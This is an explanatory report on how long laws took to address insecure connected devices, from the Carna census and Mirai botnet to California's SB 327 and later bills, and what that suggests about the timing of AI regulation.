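# How long regulation lagged connected-device insecurity, and what that predicts for AI

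## How can the delay between a technology and its rules be measured?

A connected device is a physical product, other than a general-purpose computer, that communicates over the internet or a local network. Such products, including webcams, door locks, fitness trackers and some washing machines, make up the Internet of Things (IoT). Each contains a small computer that an outsider may be able to take over, for instance by trying the default password set at the factory, which is often the same for every unit of a model. Companies sold these devices in very large numbers for years before any law required the products to be secure. California, the United Kingdom and the European Union have since passed such laws, at widely different times, and legislators now face a similar question about when to regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

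There are at least a dozen ways to measure how late those laws came, depending on which events mark the start and end of the delay.

### Why makers ship insecure devices

A webcam usually keeps working after an attacker takes it over. In October 2016, someone assembled a botnet, a large group of compromised machines under one attacker's control, from cameras and digital video recorders. They used it to flood Dyn, a company that websites relied on to make their addresses work, and Twitter, Reddit and PayPal were down for most of a day. A month later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier told the US Congress that the owners did not care, because their cameras still worked, and the sellers did not care, because they had moved on to newer models (*Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*, 2016). The attack harmed Dyn and the websites' users instead. Economists call harm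 to people who took no part in a sale an externality, and Schneier called it "invisible pollution".

Most buyers cannot recognise a secure device, which makes it hard for them to insist on one. *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021) is the impact assessment that the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wrote to support legislation. It cites a survey of 6,482 people in which about half did not place security among their top four considerations when buying a smart device. Of that half, 72% said they assumed the maker had already built it in. The consumer group Which? examined 253 products between 2019 and 2021 and found that only four had clear information on how long they would receive security updates.

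Security also costs money. A maker may have to hire specialists, redesign hardware, respond to outsiders who report flaws and supply updates for years, but the market rewards low prices and early release. DCMS was arguing for regulation, and what people say about security in a survey may differ from what they would pay for. Still, EU legislators described much the same problems in the opening recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. They cited widespread flaws, inconsistent updates and users who lack the information to choose more secure products.

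The danger also continues after a rule takes effect, because a law on new products leaves the old ones in use. Schneier told Congress that video recorders stay in use for a decade and refrigerators for twenty-five years, and that nobody could patch the cameras and recorders behind the Dyn attack.

### Choosing the two dates

The delay is usually measured from mass deployment, when large numbers of people buy or use the technology. This delay from deployment ends when a binding rule applies, meaning a legal duty that an authority can enforce, rather than guidance or a voluntary code. Mass deployment has no official date, so whoever measures the delay has to pick a point on a sales curve. A lower point gives an earlier start date, and so a longer delay for every legislature.

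The delay from first warning begins instead with the first well-documented evidence of the danger. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts had to find that date for each hazard they covered. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, the first credible warning about asbestos from 1898, and a comparable signal about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, from 1974, though the agency conceded that some would put the CFC clues earlier. This measure also relies on hindsight, because the agency's cases are hazards that turned out to be real, and an official in 1898 had no way of knowing which of that year's warnings would hold up.

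The first large harm, meaning the first widely felt damage, is generally the easiest starting date to establish because newspapers report it. Measuring from it also makes legislators look fastest, because it leaves out the years when somebody knew of the problem but nothing had yet gone badly wrong.

The delay can be measured up to the date when a legislator proposes a bill, the legislature enacts it, its duties start to apply, or an authority first acts on a breach. These dates can be years apart. In the UK, an Act passed in 2022, detailed regulations followed in 2023, and the duties took effect on 29 April 2024, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (DSIT, 2024), a survey of manufacturers for the UK's science and technology ministry. One law may also have several application dates. The EU's AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but its core requirements for high-risk AI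 systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*).

Liu, who writes about AI in robots, also proposes a test for what should count as a regulatory response. A change in an enforceable obligation counts, as does the opening of a formal regulatory review, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Under this test, the measured delay can end before a binding rule exists.

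An example with invented dates shows how much the measured delay depends on the chosen start and end points. A smart door lock goes on mass sale in 2008. In 2013 a researcher publishes a way to open it from the street, and in 2018 burglars use the method across a city. A legislator proposes a lock-security bill later that year. The legislature enacts it in 2019, its duties apply from 2020, and the regulator fines the first manufacturer in 2023.

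| Years from | to bill proposed (2018) | to law enacted (2019) | to duties applied (2020) | to first enforcement (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass sale (2008) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| first documented warning (2013) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| first large harm (2018) | under 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. The rules arrived in 2020, two years after the burglaries and twelve years after the locks, so a minister can truthfully cite the shorter delay and a consumer group the longer one.

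Burglary was a crime throughout, so neither figure means that the locks were outside the law until then. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses notes that people who complain that law cannot "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would be. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses points out that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) sorts the legal trouble that follows new technology into four kinds: society may need a special law for some new conduct, lawyers may be unsure how an old rule applies, an old rule may catch too much or too little, or an old rule's original justification may have disappeared. Counting years from deployment to a new statute makes most sense where society needs a special law. Device security fits that description fairly well, at least in Britain, where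 DCMS noted that existing regulation covered the safety of consumer products but not their security.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than legal institutions adapt to it. Part of the delay comes from procedure and habit. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) points out that policymakers often leave a law unchanged for five to ten years after writing it, while expert knowledge of generative AI can become outdated within months.

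Reuel and Undheim's main example is the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with obligations that rose with the risk of each use. Then general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products, spread through the economy. Because these models did not fit a scheme organised around uses, negotiators had to add provisions for them midway. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective for such models if they had taken off after it was enacted. The episode illustrates the risk of legislating early as much as the risk of legislating slowly, because the Commission acted before the technology spread and negotiators still had to rework part of its text.

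The best-known account of why timing is hard is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British historian of science David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can change a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time "these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these problems were clear, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other technologies too. Companies and users with a stake in the existing arrangement also resist change.

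The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds. Croy objects that people learn about a technology by degrees. In 1990, for example, forecasters could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could say far more about it than their predecessors could about the petrol car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that a new technology often carries an old kind of risk. A new engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand, and most of the big successes in controlling environmental and safety risks over the past forty years were of this sort. Even so, regulators usually started late, and manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone cleaned them up. Regulators then caught up because it is easier to win the argument for acting as a problem grows. Starting late and catching up is tolerable only where the damage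 done in the meantime can be undone.

Insecure devices fit the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that established technologies are hard to control, much better than the first, that harms are hard to foresee. Schneier told Congress that flooding attacks were "neither new nor sophisticated", so ignorance is a weak excuse for legislators' inaction. Late control was difficult, though, because people already had unpatchable recorders in their homes. With AI, lack of knowledge may be a real obstacle. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists diffuse, weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and a general-purpose model looks closer to that description than a webcam with a factory password does.

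### When waiting is reasonable

Some delay is deliberate. The strongest recent defence of it is *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by the law professor Gregory Dickinson. He argues that legislators who act early have to guess where a technology is going, and that their guesses can lock in early designs, discourage experiment and entrench existing companies. Meanwhile the general law of contract, fraud and negligence applies from the first day. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic to regulation, but in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* they share the worry that detailed mandates can freeze early assumptions into law. The midway repair of the AI Act gives this worry some support.

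Dickinson's argument fits some harms better than others. Much of the history Dickinson cites concerns scares over things like novels, comic books and video games. Connected devices posed a concrete danger, and general law offered an injured bystander such as Dyn no obvious remedy against the camera makers. Schneier listed a new liability for manufacturers among the things Congress would have to create.

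Governments also have more ordinary reasons to wait. They may want to try persuasion first. DCMS recorded that the British government had always preferred to let the market solve the problem, and ministers published a voluntary code of practice before they turned to legislation. Legislatures also leave time between passing a law and applying it so that firms can redesign their products and sell existing stock. DCMS's central estimate was that shops would have to throw away a tenth of their connected products as non-compliant, and longer notice should reduce that waste.

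However, the European Environment Agency points out that the costs of prevention fall soon and on identifiable firms, while the harm from inaction falls on more diffuse groups of people, usually later. Even a well-intentioned legislature will tend to wait too long if it compares the two as they appear at the time. Schneier also worried that a government that waits for a fatal disaster will then legislate hastily and badly.

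Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are quick and cheap to reverse. Croy replies that in a technology's early days nobody can say what that flexibility will cost or how much of it is worthwhile. Reuel and Undheim nonetheless apply a similar idea to AI, proposing that governments impose binding minimum standards now and revise them as knowledge improves. Under that approach, a short delay is less risky because the first version of the rule does not have to be right.

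### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters predicting how long binding AI rules will take can start with a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. They then adjust this first estimate for whatever is special about the case at hand. The set of past cases they treat as comparable is the reference class. For AI it might be connected devices, all consumer products, or everything that runs on software, and each choice would probably give a different number. A usable base rate needs comparable cases and consistent dates, and it must include cases where no rule has yet come.

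Cases should be independent of each other as well as similar in the kind of risk and the kind of legislature. DCMS reported that Australia and India had drafted codes with the same thirteen principles as the British code, and that Singapore's labelling scheme and Finland's certification scheme both rested on a European standard that British officials had helped to write. Because of these links, the five countries, which acted within a few years of each other, may be closer to one or two independent observations than to five.

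Delays are comparable only if they are measured between the same two events for each technology. In the door-lock example, the delay for a single law ranges from under one year to fifteen, depending on the events chosen. A list that measures one technology from first harm to enactment and another from mass sale to first enforcement will therefore mostly reflect the difference in method.

Leaving out technologies that still have no binding rules can make the delay look shorter than it is, and they are easy to overlook because there is no statute to look up. Suppose three of five technologies received binding rules after 6, 8 and 10 years, and the other two still have none after 15 and 20. The average delay for the three regulated technologies is 8 years. For all five, the median is 10 years and the average is at least (6 + 8 + 10 + 15 + 20) / 5 = 11.8 years, since the last two delays are still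 growing. Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored, meaning that the delay is known only to be longer than the time elapsed so far. A technology that has gone two years without a rule is also censored, so it provides little evidence yet of how long legislators will take.

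## When did insecure connected devices become a mass problem, and who knew?

For connected devices, mass deployment is the hardest of the three possible starting dates to determine, because firms' estimates of how many are in use differ.

### Counting the devices

Most of the figures come from market research firms. Gartner (2014) put the number of connected devices in use in 2009 at 0.9 billion, excluding PCs, tablets and smartphones. Gartner (2015) gave totals of 3.8 billion for 2014 and 4.9 billion for 2015, and Gartner (2017) forecast 8.4 billion for 2017. IoT Analytics, a German research firm, publishes the most regular public series for later years. Its *State of the IoT 2018* (2018) gave a figure of 7 billion devices, its *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) gave 11.7 billion, and IoT Analytics (2025) expected 21.1 billion by the end of 2025.

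| Year | Connected devices in use worldwide (billions) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.9 | Gartner |
| 2014 | 3.8 | Gartner |
| 2015 | 4.9 | Gartner |
| 2016 | 6.4 (forecast) | Gartner |
| 2017 | 8.4 (forecast) | Gartner |
| 2018 | 7.0 (mid-year) | IoT Analytics |
| 2020 | 11.7 | IoT Analytics |
| 2021 | 12.3 | IoT Analytics |
| 2022 | 14.4 | IoT Analytics |
| 2023 | 16.7 | IoT Analytics |
| 2024 | 18.5 | IoT Analytics |
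| 2025 | 21.1 (forecast) | IoT Analytics |

The table's drop of 1.4 billion devices between 2017 and 2018 comes from a change in how devices were counted. IoT Analytics counts only active connections, which excludes an unused fitness tracker, and it counts a gateway once instead of counting every sensor behind it. The table therefore contains two series, and only the growth within each one means much.

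Other firms' figures for 2018 varied even more. IHS Markit's *Number of Connected IoT Devices to Top 31 Billion in 2018* (2018) gives a total more than four times that of IoT Analytics. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, gave 6.3 billion for 2017 in *IoT* and 10.3 billion for 2018 in *IoT connections forecast*. Nobody else recorded growth of 63% in a year, so GSMA Intelligence had probably changed what it counted. By 2020 the estimates were closer together. *Are there 50 Billion IoT Devices yet* (2021), a post on the telecoms blog 3G4G, compares 13.1 billion from the GSMA with 12.4 billion from the equipment maker Ericsson. Ericsson's figure for the end of 2025 is 22.3 billion, within about 6% of the IoT Analytics figure.

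Forecasts of connected devices were much less accurate than counts. In 2010 Ericsson's chief executive predicted 50 billion devices by 2020, about four times the company's own later count. Gartner lowered its 2020 forecast from 26 billion to 20.8 billion, then to 20.4 billion. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion devices for 2025, which was nearly right, but in 2020 it raised that forecast to 30.9 billion. A starting date for the mass problem should rest on the devices people already had at home and at work, not on industry forecasts.

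Gartner's early figures give a rough date for mass deployment. The total grew from 0.9 billion to 3.8 billion devices in five years, or about 33% a year. At that pace, it would have passed one billion in 2010 and two billion in 2012. The laws at issue here mostly concern consumer products, which made up about 60% of Gartner's total for 2014. If the share was similar earlier, consumer devices passed one billion around the end of 2011, so 2012 is a reasonable central date.

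The threshold of a billion is a convention, and other choices are defensible. Including business devices would move the date to 2010. A threshold of two billion consumer devices would move it to about 2014, since Gartner (2014) put the 2013 total at 1.84 billion. The range of 2010 to 2014 also covers a good deal of error in the counts, because at 33% annual growth, a total that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by just under two and a half years. Households were buying routers well before 2010, so anyone who considers the router the typical insecure device could argue for a date some years earlier.

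None of these totals measures insecurity. They include Bluetooth headsets, which can't be reached over the internet, and factory equipment behind company firewalls. Insecurity became a mass problem because anyone on the internet could log in to a large number of devices, and the first good evidence of that number came from people who were breaking in.

### What people found before 2016

TRENDnet, a Californian company, sold its SecurView cameras for home security and baby monitoring, and described them as "secure". In January 2012 a hacker published a flaw that let anyone with a camera's internet address watch its video, and in some cases listen. Others then posted links to live feeds from nearly 700 cameras, some showing babies asleep in their cribs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRENDnet had failed to design and test its software with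 reasonable care since at least April 2010. It also alleged that the company had sent customers' passwords across the internet in readable text, although free software would have protected them.

The hackers who traded the links knew about the flaw before TRENDnet did. According to FTC (2013), the company was not following online discussion of its products, which delayed it in finding and fixing the problem. It then put a patch on its website and tried to tell customers to download it, but strangers could still watch the cameras of owners who missed the message.

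The FTC announced a settlement with TRENDnet on 4 September 2013 (Kerr 2013, *FTC settles complaint over hacked security cameras*). TRENDnet had to stop misrepresenting the security of its cameras, set up a security programme, submit to an outside assessment every two years for twenty years, and give customers two years of free help. It was the FTC's first case against the seller of an everyday internet-connected product. The case was a limited warning because it concerned one company's faulty software and several hundred households, and the order bound only TRENDnet. But it shows that a national regulator understood the problem by 2013. The four commissioners voted unanimously, and the agency had already scheduled a workshop on the Internet of Things for that November.

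Around 2011, after someone suggested it as a joke, an anonymous researcher, or a small group, tried logging in to random internet addresses with "root" as both username and password. The attempts worked often enough to imply at least 100,000 open devices. The researcher then wrote a small program that logged in to such devices, installed itself and used each one to look for more. From March to December 2012 the resulting network, the Carna botnet, ran on about 420,000 devices without their owners' permission and scanned the whole internet.

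The researcher published the findings anonymously as *Internet Census 2012*. It counted about 1.2 million distinct unprotected devices, which was a minimum because it left out devices that lacked the command for reading their hardware address. The vast majority were consumer routers or set-top boxes, but some were industrial control systems and door security systems. The devices were spread across countries and internet providers, and the researcher concluded that default or empty passwords were a problem for the entire industry. The census is weak evidence in some respects, because its author was anonymous, the experiment was illegal, and nobody could audit the method. But the researcher released all the data, and specialists took it seriously enough to work with it.

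By early 2012, at least one attacker was already taking over these devices to flood targets with traffic. While testing, the researcher found a file on one device containing commands for such attacks. It belonged to Aidra, a malicious botnet whose code had come out only days earlier. Carna reached roughly one hundred thousand devices in its first day, and the researcher estimated that Aidra took over a little more than half that many. The researcher then programmed Carna to block Aidra from the devices Carna had entered.

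The researcher announced the findings on a public security mailing list on Sunday 17 March 2013. One subscriber, Jeff (2013), replied that the fault seemed to lie with manufacturers or with the internet providers that supplied the equipment, and named companies. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported the 1.2 million devices, mentioning webcams, routers and printers. By 21 March the security company Rapid7 had published a commentary, *Internet Census 2012* (2013), which described the default passwords and how the researcher had used them. In August Shukla (2013) presented the data in Xi'an at a conference of network operators from the Asia-Pacific region, and pointed out that one machine checking one address per second would need 117.5 years to cover the internet, whereas 420,000 machines could do it in under three hours. Security staff, network operators and journalists therefore had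 the facts in 2013, but most owners did not, since a router cannot alert its household that somebody else is using it.

BASHLITE, another malware family that preceded the large attacks of 2016, also broke into devices by guessing default passwords and then used them to flood targets with traffic. It used only six usernames and fourteen passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) lists three other names for it (LizardStresser, Torlus and Gafgyt), which suggests that several groups of analysts had found it separately.

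### Mirai

Mirai, the botnet that made the problem famous, was an improved version of BASHLITE. An infected camera or router tried random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old, unencrypted protocol that many manufacturers had left switched on. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them the factory settings of particular cameras, video recorders and routers. If a pair worked, it sent the address to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then joined the search and waited for commands to attack. Restarting a device removed Mirai but did not change the password, so another infected device could immediately log in again.

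Antonakakis and colleagues, who came from several American universities and from companies including Google, Akamai and Cloudflare, reconstructed Mirai's history from July 2016 to February 2017. They relied mainly on a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that recorded any traffic that arrived. Mirai's search traffic had a numbering quirk that chance alone would have produced about 86 times in that period. The telescope recorded it 116.2 billion times, which leaves little doubt that the traffic was Mirai's. The team also collected copies of the malware with decoy devices, recorded the attackers' orders with a program that posed as an infected machine, and used internet-wide scans to help identify makes and models. Firms that had dealt with the attacks supplied the addresses the attack traffic came from.

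This method measures the botnet's size better than its make-up. The team counted only machines that were searching at the start of each hour, because home internet addresses change often and a simple tally of addresses would have counted the same camera many times. The team could name a device type or manufacturer for less than a third of the responses it collected. Among those, routers were as prominent as cameras and recorders, which had dominated early press reports.

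Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. It infected 834 devices in its first minute, about 11,000 within ten minutes and nearly 65,000 within 20 hours, doubling roughly every 75 minutes at first. Older computer worms had spread faster. Blaster, which attacked Windows PCs, doubled every nine minutes. Mirai's speed was predictable. *Internet Census 2012*, published more than three years earlier, included the Carna researcher's calculation that a program spreading this way would double about once an hour and find a hundred thousand open devices in 16.5 hours.

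"Understanding the Mirai Botnet", by Antonakakis and colleagues, reports a steady 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices through September 2016. On 30 September somebody released the source code, and rival operators began running their own versions. Infections peaked at about 600,000 in late November and fell to around 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Factory passwords do not explain the peak, because one of the new versions spread through a software flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. That version knocked out service at Deutsche Telekom, but the company could patch its routers automatically, and infections there soon fell. A rule against default passwords would have done a great deal to limit Mirai in September but little to stop that version, and the paper describes randomised passwords as only a first step.

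The attacks that brought Mirai to public attention began on 18 September, against the French hosting company OVH. On 21 September, another hit Krebs on Security, the website of the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs. The site had survived more than 250 attacks since 2012, but this one reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average. The evidence tying it to Mirai is strong, because 96% of a sample of nearly 13,000 attacking addresses were also searching for new victims in Mirai's distinctive way. The team has no comparable evidence for the OVH attacks, because their record of attack orders starts on 27 September.

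On 21 October 2016, 23 separate attack orders sent between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC hit Dyn and disrupted sites including Amazon, GitHub and Netflix. The overlap with Mirai was 71% in this attack, so other machines may have taken part. Dyn does not seem to have been the real target. The same orders also hit PlayStation systems, and others sent at around the same time hit Xbox Live and companies that host online games. The most likely explanation is that somebody with a grudge or a business interest in gaming accidentally took down a large part of the American web.

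Mirai attacked across borders, which limits what a national law can do. On the day of the Krebs attack, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam held 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the botnet's targets over the whole study were in the United States. A US law requiring safer cameras could not have protected Dyn unless manufacturers had also sold the improved models in other countries.

### The starting dates

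| Starting point | Date used | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass deployment | 2012 | 2010 to 2014 |
| First documented warning | 17 March 2013 | January 2012 to March 2013, possibly earlier |
| First large harm | 21 October 2016 | 18 September to 21 October 2016 |

The date for mass deployment is the least certain of these and could be wrong by two years in either direction.

The Carna announcement of March 2013 is the best choice for the date of the warning because it was public, gave numbers, explained how the break-ins worked and covered the whole industry. A reader who accepts a flaw in one manufacturer's cameras as sufficient warning would use January 2012 instead. The knowledge is certainly older than the announcement, since *Internet Census 2012* calls "root" with "root" the "classic" login, which implies that it was already well known. Any error in the March 2013 date would therefore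 make it too late, and so understate how long legislators took to act.

The first large harm can be dated to within about a month. The attacks on OVH and Krebs came first and broke records, but they hit one hosting company and one website. The Dyn attack was the first that ordinary internet users noticed in large numbers, and it serves as the starting date whether or not it prompted any of the laws that followed. Counting the exposure of several hundred families' homes as a large harm would move the date back to January 2012, before anyone had published the Carna results, and lengthen the legislative lag by almost five years.

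## How did California pass the first device security law, and what did the rest of the United States do?

California's law began as a placeholder bill, which state legislators often file to meet a deadline before writing the real one. On 13 February 2017, a little under four months after the Dyn attack, State Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced Senate Bill 327 (SB 327), which would have made "a nonsubstantive change" to an existing privacy statute. On 20 March, she amended the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2017) to cover connected devices. The lawyers Marshall and Millar report in *California Considers Connected Product Security and Data Collection Notice Requirements* that she nicknamed it the "Teddy Bear and Toaster Act".

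Jackson was concerned largely with toys that record conversations. In Government Technology's *Two Bills Before California Governor Would Tighten Security Privacy of IoT Devices*, she said she acted after hearing from constituents and learning that Germany had banned the doll My Friend Cayla, which American shops could still sell. The doll could record a child's conversation and send it to the manufacturer. So the March text was as much a privacy bill as a security bill. It would have required devices to have reasonable security features, signal when they were collecting information, and get consent before collecting more than their stated function needed. Sellers would have had to give buyers a short written notice of what the device could record.

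### How the bill shrank

The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Jackson chaired, heard the bill on 9 May 2017. Two Democrats, Bob Hertzberg and Henry Stern, at first abstained, and Hertzberg said, "I see a hundred holes in this deal." They provided the votes the bill needed to pass after Jackson promised to work with industry on its concerns, according to Government Technology's *Tech Industry, Lawmakers at Odds Over Rules for Internet-Connected Devices*. The committee passed the bill 5 to 2.

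The first cuts came within days, in the California Legislature's version of 17 May, which limited the signal mainly to audio, video and location data and moved the notice from the point of sale to the packaging or the product's website. The 26 May version dropped the signal and exempted motor vehicles, but it added a requirement that the notice explain how and how often a device collected information. On 1 June Jackson moved the bill to the Senate's inactive file, where it stayed until 11 January 2018, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *CA SB327*. This pause of more than seven months was over a third of the time between the bill's introduction and signature.

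When the bill came back, the notice and consent requirements were gone and only the security duty remained. The Senate passed it 28–9 on 22 January 2018. The Assembly's 6 August rewrite added the password rules, left enforcement to public lawyers and set a starting date of 1 January 2020. It also tied SB 327 to Assembly Bill 1906, a near-identical bill by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, so that neither could take effect without the other. The Assembly passed SB 327 by 53–22 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day. Governor Jerry Brown signed both bills on 28 September 2018, giving manufacturers 15 months to prepare.

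| | First full text (20 March 2017) | Enacted text (28 September 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Reasonable features suited to the device and its information | Much the same, with three stated conditions |
| Passwords | Nothing specific | Two accepted methods |
| Signal when collecting information | Required | Absent |
| Consent to extra collection | Required | Absent |
| Notice at point of sale | Required | Absent |
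| Telling buyers about security patches | Required | Absent |
| Devices covered | Anything able to connect to the internet or to another connected device | Anything able to connect to the internet that has an Internet Protocol or Bluetooth address |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Public lawyers only |
| Starting date | Not specified | 1 January 2020 |

Most of the provisions legislators cut would have protected owners from the manufacturer, not from intruders. The exception is the duty to tell buyers about security patches, which might have helped the TRENDnet owners who missed the company's message.

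### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327*, enacted in 2018, requires manufacturers to equip each connected device with a "reasonable security feature or features". These must be appropriate to the device's nature and function and to the information it may handle, and designed to protect the device and its information from unauthorised access, use, modification, disclosure or destruction. The legislature did not define "reasonable" or "appropriate", and it gave no agency the power to define them by regulation.

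The law is more specific about devices that people can log in to from outside the local network. The login counts as a reasonable security feature if the factory gives each unit its own password, or if the device makes the user create a new login before using it for the first time. Mirai spread through factory logins that met neither condition, where every unit had the same password and the device never asked its owner to change it.

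Lawyers disagreed about whether meeting one of the password conditions is enough. The law firm King & Spalding described the conditions as "safe harbors" that would satisfy the law. But Arnold & Porter, another firm, warned in *California Governor Signs into Law Bill Requiring Internet-Connected Devices* (2018) that a manufacturer could still fail the general test if its passwords were too easy to guess.

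The drafting history favours Arnold & Porter's reading. In the 6 August version of the bill, a login that met either condition counted as reasonable. The enacted clause begins "Subject to all of the requirements of subdivision (a)", which refers to the general test. The Assembly must have added those words on 24 August, the only time it amended the bill after 6 August. They would serve little purpose if a unique password always satisfied the law.

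The August amendments also extended the law to devices with a Bluetooth address. The earlier wording covered only devices with an Internet Protocol address, so it might have left out a Bluetooth toy such as Cayla, the doll that had prompted Jackson to act.

Arnold & Porter thought the law probably covered computers, smartphones, cars and televisions, which is wider than the usual meaning of a connected device. But the law sets no minimum length or complexity for passwords, and it does not require manufacturers to supply updates, say how long they will supply them, or give outsiders a way to report flaws. Nothing in it suggests that a manufacturer would have to recall devices that people already owned.

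Only the state's Attorney General, a city attorney, a county counsel or a district attorney can enforce the law, so a customer with a hijacked camera cannot sue under it. The law also doesn't specify a penalty, whereas the statute that Jackson's placeholder would have amended lets customers recover up to $3,000 for a wilful breach of a different privacy rule. Public lawyers can probably use California's Unfair Competition Law instead, which covers any unlawful business practice. That law applies whether or not another statute mentions it, according to *SB 898 (Weber Pierson)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill.

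### Which objections held up

The Security Industry Association (2017), which represented about 800 makers and installers of security equipment, argued against the bill in a letter to Jackson on 3 May 2017. It was responding to the March text, and several of its complaints were about duties that legislators later removed.

The Association argued that regulation was premature because the technology was at a "nascent" stage. That was wrong, since consumers already had more than a billion connected devices by about 2012 and attackers had been using them in botnets for years. The Association also predicted that early rules would hold back growth. According to IoT Analytics, the number of connected devices in use worldwide rose by more than half between 2020 and 2024, so the law did not stop the market from growing. That is weak evidence about regulation's effect in general, because one state's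 light rule would have little visible effect on a worldwide total.

The claim that the bill duplicated existing law was partly right. California already required businesses to protect residents' personal information with reasonable security, and Jackson's bill borrowed much of that wording. At the May hearing, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the FTC had recently reached a $2.2 million settlement with the television maker Vizio for collecting viewers' information without consent. Federal law also required companies to get parents' consent before collecting data from young children online.

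But these rules protected personal information, so they would not cover a video recorder that helped to flood Dyn with traffic but leaked nothing about its owner. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, cited Mirai as one reason for new legislation in *Support for SB-327 Information Privacy* (2017). It argued that manufacturers had put features and low cost ahead of security, and noted that federal health officials had conceded in 2016 that the law had "not kept pace" with products such as fitness trackers. It also told Jackson that the Cayla doll had been found to break the federal children's privacy law, but cited only a complaint asking the FTC to investigate.

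The Association's warning that detailed mandates would soon be obsolete was never properly tested, because the most detailed ones did not make it into the law. The password rule has held up reasonably well, since it names no particular technology and lets manufacturers replace passwords with another kind of login. By 2026 critics complained that the law required too little. The Assembly committee pointed out that the law did not make manufacturers tell consumers how long a device would receive security updates.

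The complaint about breadth was the most persuasive. Marshall and Millar suggested that the March definition was so wide it might cover Ethernet and USB cables, and the Association asked how a smoke detector or sprinkler system could keep signalling that it was collecting data. Even the Center for Democracy & Technology, which supported the bill, urged caution about broad design mandates. Legislators narrowed the definition and removed the signalling requirement, but left "reasonable" vague. They also barred private lawsuits, which addressed the Association's fear of frivolous litigation but weakened enforcement.

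The California Manufacturers and Technology Association also objected in 2018 that the bills would let imported devices escape. Jackson replied that products sold in the country would have to meet the standard wherever they were made. She was right about the text, which applies to anyone who manufactures devices for sale in California. However, a company that only buys finished devices and puts its own brand on them does not count as a manufacturer. The duty then falls on the factory, and a district attorney may find it hard to pursue one overseas. The exemption therefore favours the supply chain that supporters of the bill blamed. The letter from the Center for Democracy & Technology cited Schneier's account of cheap devices that companies design and build offshore, rebrand and resell.

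### Oregon's near-copy

Oregon enacted a device security law, House Bill 2395, in 2019, and its duties also began on 1 January 2020. It uses the same "reasonable security" standard and the same two password conditions as California's law. It covers only devices used mainly for personal, family or household purposes, which excludes the office and factory equipment that had worried the Security Industry Association. Violating the law is an unlawful trade practice, so Oregon's Attorney General can use existing civil penalties to enforce it.

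Oregon copied most of California's text and chose the same starting date, so its law adds almost no evidence about how long legislators take to act. It also put little new pressure on manufacturers, since a household device that met California's standard would generally have met Oregon's too.

### The 2026 attempt to add a support period

In January 2026 State Senator Akilah Weber Pierson introduced SB 898, a bill on software updates. The original version would require manufacturers to promise a minimum support period of at least five years, display it to buyers, and warn owners six months before support ended and again on the day it ended. The case for it was strong, since FTC staff had found in 2024 that the web pages for about 89% of 184 connected products did not disclose how long the product would receive software updates.

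Business groups again raised objections about breadth and duplication. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, had both opposed SB 327 and now sought changes to SB 898. In April, CalChamber (2026) told senators that the bill did not account for how modern products evolve. The Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright in *CTA Opposition to Senate Bill 898, Connected Consumer Products* (2026). According to the Assembly committee's summary, the group argued, among other things, that a single five-year minimum could not suit every product.

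Weber Pierson made large concessions in June. The amended bill replaced the five-year minimum with a period "consistent with the reasonable expectations of a consumer", which depends on the product's nature, price and advertising and on what comparable products offer. The bill would now apply only to products that need the internet for their ordinary use. Manufacturers could also shorten a promised period if, for example, they went bankrupt or a supplier withdrew an essential service. As in 2017, most of the opponents' specific complaints had led to amendments.

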